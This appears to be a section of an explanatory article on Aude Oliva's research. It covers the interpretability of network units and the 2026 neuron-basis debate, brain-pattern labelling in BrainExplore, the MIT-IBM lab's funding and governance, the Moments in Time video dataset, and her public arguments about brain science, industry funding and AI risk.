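Scores range from 0 for a useless detector to 1 for a perfect one. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, yet about 99 per cent of the pictures above its threshold did not show butterflies.

The 99 per cent figure makes the unit seem worse than it is, because only about one picture in 580 was a monarch. Given its score and the 72 monarchs it missed, the unit must have rejected at least 87 per cent of the other pictures, but even a small share of 720,000 pictures far outnumbers 1,241 monarchs. Still, nobody could use this unit alone to find a monarch. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the best unit in the network detected 8 per cent of the pictures in its category.

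They also used a program to generate pictures that activated each unit as strongly as possible, and asked volunteers whether the pictures showed an object, an animal or a place. At least 80 per cent of volunteers said yes for 59 per cent of the units in the output layer, but for fewer than 5 per cent of the units in two inner layers. Colours and textures did not count, so the test could not show whether any units detect those.

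The evidence is thinner for the networks in Oliva's studies. Gale and colleagues tested three units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus", two of them from networks trained on places, and none reached 75 per cent precision. But they scored whole pictures by a single label, while Network Dissection compares pixels. Their method would count a unit's correct response to a bus in the background of a picture labelled "traffic light" as a false alarm.

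They acknowledged that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They also cited experiments in which switching off the units most selective for an object harmed recognition of that object more than of others, so the units contribute something specific. On this evidence, a unit's name describes its strongest responses fairly well but is a poor guide to its other responses.

### Units that mix concepts

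Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic were more pessimistic. Their best-known example was a unit in InceptionV1, an image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than units spreads each concept over several units, so that each unit takes part in several unrelated concepts. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the units' activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The more pessimistic view is compatible with the rotation test, since units can be easier to name than random mixtures but harder to name than features chosen for the purpose.

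In 2026 opinion began to shift back. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, showed that the neurons of language models are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which means, roughly, that explaining an output takes about as few neurons as features. In October Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to publish the original evidence for superposition, wrote that he and others had misread that evidence.

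Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* covers both image and language models. Almost none of the last-layer units were easy to interpret in the original InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), one of the networks in the 2017 study. When Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100 per cent were. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. If he is right, the unit looked mixed because people lacked a word for what it detects.

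Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in one language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function if positive and negative responses are counted separately. He called the essay a working hypothesis and warned that the figure depends on how many weak responses one counts. Gale and colleagues had found the same difficulty with the butterfly unit.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the November study from Anthropic, dealt only with language models. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they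 sampled, though it could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a single language model. Most of its neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accepted that some neurons do mix meanings. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of the model's neuron responses raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in error to 23 open language models. For each piece of text, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to explain even if each neuron is clear.

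Other critics were blunter. *Media Monitor* reported that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models was understood.

The retrained InceptionV1 is the most relevant of the new results because Oliva and her co-authors studied image networks. It suggests that looking at single units was the right approach in the 2017 study, and that some of the mess in older networks came from their design. The findings on language models are encouraging but do not necessarily apply to image networks.

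### From mini-brains to brains

At a meeting in Boston in March 2018, Oliva related this work to the study of real brains. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Dissecting Artificial Intelligence to Better Understand the Human Brain* (2018), she called artificial networks "mini-brains that can be studied, changed, evaluated" and compared with human responses. She said they would give neuroscientists "some sort of sketch" of how a real brain may work. She described a network trained on more than 10 million pictures of about 350 kinds of place. It learned that bedrooms have beds, as her team had expected, but it also unexpectedly learned that parks have dogs and living rooms have cats.

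The press release also calls such a model "entirely transparent", though not in a quotation from Oliva. This is true in the sense that a researcher can record every unit's response to any picture and switch any unit off, which nobody can do with a living person's brain. But this access doesn't guarantee understanding, as years of argument over one cat-and-car unit show. Oliva's own word, "sketch", fits the evidence better.

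Seven years later, Oliva and Torralba co-authored *BrainExplore* (2025) with Navve Wasserman, Matias Cosarinsky and others. It was an attempt to label patterns of activity in the human brain much as Network Dissection labels units in a network. Wasserman and Cosarinsky, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, were joint first authors.

They used existing fMRI recordings of eight people, each of whom had seen about 10,000 photographs. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold a great many nerve cells. For each visual region, the researchers had a program learn a set of patterns p₁, p₂ and so on, such that the response to any picture is approximately a weighted sum:

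response ≈ c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + …

The researchers tried several ways of finding the patterns, including sparse autoencoders, and applied them to the brain responses alone, without the pictures. Because 10,000 pictures per person is not many, they also used a model that predicts a person's brain response from a picture, and added its predictions for about 120,000 more pictures.

To name a pattern, the researchers took the pictures with the largest weights for it. One AI model captioned these pictures, and another proposed what they had in common. The researchers built a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts from the proposals, then had a model mark which concepts applied to each picture. A pattern's score for a concept is the share of its top 0.2 per cent of pictures that show the concept, adjusted upward for rare concepts.

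With measured responses alone, single voxels matched an average of 42 concepts per person at a score above 0.5, and sparse autoencoders matched 104. With predicted responses added, these averages rose to 86 and 219. Sparse autoencoders combined with independent component analysis matched 250 concepts, or 19 per cent of the dictionary. The researchers found patterns for surfing, tennis and brushing teeth in a region known to respond to bodies and actions, and separate patterns for landscapes, commercial buildings and stone architecture in a region known to respond to places.

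The large gain from predicted responses calls for some caution because a model computed those responses from the pictures, so part of the gain may come from regularities in the model rather than in the brain. Wasserman and colleagues checked their explanations against measured responses that they had held back, but the final score averages measured and predicted data. The score also has the weakness that Gale and colleagues found in the 2014 study. It counts how many of a pattern's top pictures show surfing but leaves out how many surfing pictures evoke the pattern.

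Agreement between people is also mixed. In the region for places, any two people shared 75 per cent of the concepts on average, and all eight shared 44 per cent. The overlap among all eight was greater than chance in six of the nine regions tested. In the other three, the overlap was not greater than chance, whether the researchers compared two people, four or eight. The researchers accept that they need experiments designed to confirm the new patterns.

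## The MIT-IBM lab and her public case for AI research

In 2017, the year Network Dissection came out, Oliva joined the leadership of a new laboratory that MIT and IBM run together. Most of her positions since then have involved links between university research and companies.

### IBM's money and how projects get it

IBM announced the lab in September 2017 and committed $240 million over ten years. According to MIT CSAIL's *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, more than 100 scientists, professors and students would work at IBM's research site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and on the neighbouring MIT campus. They would study algorithms, hardware and quantum computing for AI, its uses in industries such as health care, and its effects on the economy. The partners also wanted MIT staff and students to start companies based on the lab's inventions.

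MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* put the part of the $240 million for MIT research at $90 million. The rest presumably pays for IBM's own staff and equipment, though Axios (2017) described the full sum as a donation to MIT. The lab spent $9.4 million in the academic year 2020–21, close to the $9 million a year that MIT's share implies.

That spending figure comes from the lab's annual report, published by MIT (2021), which also explains how the lab funds projects. Researchers submit proposals, and experts from MIT and IBM review each one. A steering committee with two members from each side advises, and the lab's two chairs, one from MIT and one from IBM, make the final decision. In its first four years, the lab received more than 330 proposals and made 125 grants.

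Other companies can join the lab as members. By 2021 seven had joined, including Samsung, Wells Fargo and the medical device maker Boston Scientific, bringing in another $30 million. Each member sponsors between one and five projects, gets help from IBM's software engineers and can meet MIT students. The lab worked with Boston Scientific, for example, on automated inspection in manufacturing.

### Executive director, then director

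Torralba became the lab's first MIT director in September 2017, alongside an IBM director. Oliva joined the leadership the same year and was MIT executive director by spring 2018. That June, according to MIT News' *MIT announces leadership of its Quest for Intelligence*, Torralba also became the first director of the Quest, a campus-wide programme to study human intelligence and build tools based on the findings. Oliva became the Quest's executive director, so for a time she was his deputy at both the lab and the Quest.

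Oliva succeeded Torralba as the lab's MIT director between June 2018 and early 2021. By early 2021, according to MIT School of Science's *James DiCarlo named director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*, she held that post and was about to lead the Quest's work with industry. Torralba stayed involved through the steering committee.

In October 2021 she also became director of strategic industry engagement at the Schwarzman College of Computing, a post she still holds, in which she arranges large collaborations between the college and companies. She was the first head of the Science Hub, which MIT and Amazon launched that month to fund work on AI and robotics. She has also co-led MIT's AI Hardware Program, which aims to make AI systems use less energy.

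### A million three-second videos

Oliva worked with Dan Gutfreund, who worked on video analysis at IBM, on Moments in Time, one of the lab's first projects. They wanted computers to recognise events as well as objects and places. "A lot of things in the world change from one second to the next," Oliva told MIT Technology Review (2017) when the video collection came out that December.

In *Moments in Time Dataset*, Monfort, Andonian and colleagues (2018) described a million three-second clips, each labelled with one of 339 verbs. They chose three seconds partly because people can hold changing information in working memory for about that long. A longer event can then be treated as a sequence of clips. For example, someone who picks up an object and runs may be stealing it, saving it or playing a sport, depending on the setting.

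To choose the verbs, the researchers started with the 4,500 most common in English and grouped them by meaning and use. They repeatedly took the most common verb from the most frequently used group, leaving out any that were ambiguous or that a short clip could not show, such as "thinking". The actors do not have to be people. Clips of "opening" include doors, eyes and the petals of a flower. Played in reverse, the same frames would show "closing".

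The team searched more than ten online sources for videos that might match each verb and cut one random three-second clip from each video. As with Places, paid workers then answered yes or no to whether each clip matched its label, and they had to score 90 per cent on items with known answers. A training clip needed at least three votes and 75 per cent agreement, so a clip with only three votes had to be unanimous. A test clip needed at least four votes and 85 per cent agreement, so a clip with only four votes also had to be unanimous.

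The researchers trained several existing types of network on 802,264 clips and tested them on 33,900 others. The table gives the best result for each kind of input.

| What the network used | First guess correct | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Sound | 7.6% | 18.0% |
| Motion | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| Still frames | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Frames and motion | 29.5% | 56.1% |
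| All three, with several networks combined | 31.2% | 57.7% |

These scores are low, but each clip has only one label and can show several actions, so some of the first predictions marked wrong were probably reasonable. The more awkward result is that motion helped so little. The still-frame network averaged its predictions over six frames and ignored their order, so it could not tell opening from closing, yet it came within 2.4 percentage points of the best single network that used motion. Perhaps the networks of the time were bad at using movement, or many of the clips can be guessed from their setting, such as swimming from a pool.

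In an example from Oliva's slides, *The Quest for Intelligence* (2020), a network answers "washing dishes" for a clip whose correct label is "brushing". She listed five of the network's units by name, in the manner of Network Dissection: two for bathrooms and one each for a kitchen, a house and a person. None of the names refers to a movement, which suggests that the network relied on the setting. Five units from one clip prove little, but they show how she hoped named units would help people trace a mistake.

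### Language models and a new name

Oliva's later work at the lab has moved towards models that handle language, often together with images. Her profile on the lab's website lists *ConMe* (2024), a paper on testing whether such models can identify how the parts of a scene fit together. A model may recognise a cup and a table, for example, but not that the cup is on the table.

The profile also lists *Trans-LoRA* (2024), which she wrote with David Cox, the lab's IBM director, and others. LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a large model to a new task. Instead of changing a big table of weights W, the user leaves it alone and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

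W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. But the addition works only with the model it was trained for. *Trans-LoRA* describes how to move it to another model without the original training data. This would help a company that replaces its model but cannot share its customers' records.

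Oliva and Cox wrote in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023–2024 Annual Report* (2025) that a significant portion of the lab's projects had improved IBM's Granite language models and its watsonx products. Song Han and Chuang Gan, for example, developed ways to store a model's weights with fewer bits. In one case they cut memory use to a quarter and tripled the speed while preserving performance. One application translates old banking and government software from Cobol into Java.

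On 29 April 2026 the lab became the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, with quantum computing as a main subject beside AI and algorithms. It had funded a few quantum projects from the start, but Cox called them "mostly theoretical" in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*. He and Oliva remained co-directors. Effects on the economy was one of the lab's four research areas in 2017. It is not one of the three areas now, although the lab still lists a researcher on the future of work.

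MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* gives totals for the first nine years: over 210 projects, over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, and funding for more than 500 students and postdocs. The announcement does not state a budget for the new lab. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* adds 61 patent disclosures and 54 innovations that member companies put to use. These are the partners' own counts, and they are hard to compare over time. The 2021 report gave about 130 papers, but that figure covered only papers that MIT and IBM researchers wrote together, and the 1,500 may include others.

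### Her argument for brain science and industry

Oliva's public case for this kind of research has two parts, and the first is that AI should learn from people. In the abstract of a talk, MIT CSAIL's *Incorporating Insights from Cognitive Science into AI*, she proposed models that would perceive scenes, direct their attention and remember what matters in a more human way. In the abstract for her 2019 talk in Vienna, on MIT Corporate Relations' website, she went further and invited the audience to imagine that the next breakthrough in AI would come from the human brain. She was more modest in 2023, when, according to the University of York's *Mapping Responses in the Human Brain through Space and Time* (2023), she expected that recordings of the brain's response to events "could yield valuable insights" into the design of human-centred AI.

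The other part of her case is that companies turn research into tools. When the Science Hub opened, she told The Tech that industry leaders bring insights to the research, want to support new talent and "are best positioned to implement what is learned" (*MIT and Amazon launch Science Hub collaboration*, 2021).

She has also argued that the field is speeding up. In a leaflet about her research group, MIT CSAIL's *Computational Perception & Cognition*, she said that milestones in computer science that used to take six years now take six months, and predicted "several technological revolutions in a single decade". She did not explain how she counted milestones. Cox made a similar claim that is easier to check. He told IBM Research in 2026 that a language model a tenth the size of a big one can match it about a year later.

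Two objections to this case are that recent AI owes little to brain science and that company money can steer academic research. Neither objection is specific to this lab.

### How much AI owes to the brain

Some of the evidence for the first objection comes from Oliva's own circle. In AIwire's *AI Researchers Assemble 'Moments in Time'* (2017), Gutfreund credited the success of deep learning largely to "massive labeled data sets" and better computers. Oliva's slides for the Quest include a diagram of what promotes success in AI, which lists better algorithms, plentiful and good data, fast computers and special chips, but not brain science.

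The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an even better example. Its central step, attention, weighs how much each word matters to the others. Despite its name, it did not come from the study of human attention. The speaker in Stanford CS25's *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* called it "heuristically developed", then presented work showing that it can be carried out in a biologically plausible way. Researchers found that link after the transformer already worked.

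Convolutional networks go back to a 1980 design that Kunihiko Fukushima based on findings about the visual cortex. Brain science therefore contributed to the networks Oliva has studied most, though data and computing power later made them successful. According to MIT School of Science, James DiCarlo, the neuroscientist who took over the Quest, has also used links between the brain and computer vision to improve machine vision.

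Supporters can also point to what AI still does badly. In Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* (2018), Cox noted that deep learning needed enormous amounts of carefully labelled data and argued that progress would require new ideas. This was a good argument in 2018, but it is weaker now because large language models can often learn a task from a few examples, an ability they gained mainly from more text and more computing power.

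Oliva's claim that human cognition can inform AI is therefore much easier to defend than the hope that studying the brain will lead to the next breakthrough. Her own work supports the claim mostly through data and testing, such as scores of what people remember. Even the length of the clips in Moments in Time is only partly an example, since short clips also take less work to label and process.

### Who chooses the questions

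A sponsor can influence research by putting pressure on the results or by choosing which questions to fund. The lab publishes a great deal, and open publication helps with pressure on the results because other researchers can check them. It does not help much with the choice of questions, since projects that were never funded produce no papers to read.

The lab's rules give companies a say in what it researches. IBM supplies half of the steering committee and one of the two chairs who make the final awards. The lab's *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Project Report* (2026) form requires researchers on a member company's project to describe the company's use case, explain their technical advances in terms of it, and list the code they have delivered. Members helped pay for more than 80 projects, according to the 2023–2024 annual report. Oliva also has an interest in company funding, since IBM and Facebook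 have funded her research, along with the National Science Foundation and others, according to TEDxMIT.

Cox replies that practical problems can lead to general science. He told IBM Research that one MIT professor liked working with the lab because it drove him "toward interesting problems", and that the resulting insights are usually not tied to one application. He also gave the ten-year commitment and IBM's presence near the campus as reasons the partnership works. Another argument for the partnership is that AI research has become so expensive that, in Cox's view, industry increasingly dominates it. A university group that refuses company money may not be able to afford the research it wants to do.

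These are good reasons to have such a lab, but they come from Cox, one of its directors, and do not show that the lab chooses its subjects independently. The shift to language models fits IBM's commercial needs, but it also fits what most AI researchers were doing at the time, so it is not evidence of pressure from IBM. Comparing the proposals the lab turned down with those it funded would be a better test.

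### What she has said about risk

Oliva has mostly discussed risk as a matter of building reliable systems and using them well. In her slides for the Quest, she listed requirements for trustworthy AI that included human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and the ability to trace decisions back to their inputs. She also asked developers to define a system's limits and its possible misuse. Another slide covered adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system.

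In 2021 she said AI research should be "responsible, effective, and beneficial to society", according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT and Amazon establish the Science Hub*. The abstract of her October 2023 keynote in Tokyo, in MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *2023 MIT Startup Showcase in Tokyo* (2023), includes a warning about "practical and societal challenges" that were growing as more people used generative AI. It lists both creating and dispelling misinformation among the technology's uses. At the Imagination in Action conference in June 2023, she presented maps of brain activity and their possible use in studying brain disorders. She does not appear to have taken a public position on how governments should regulate AI.
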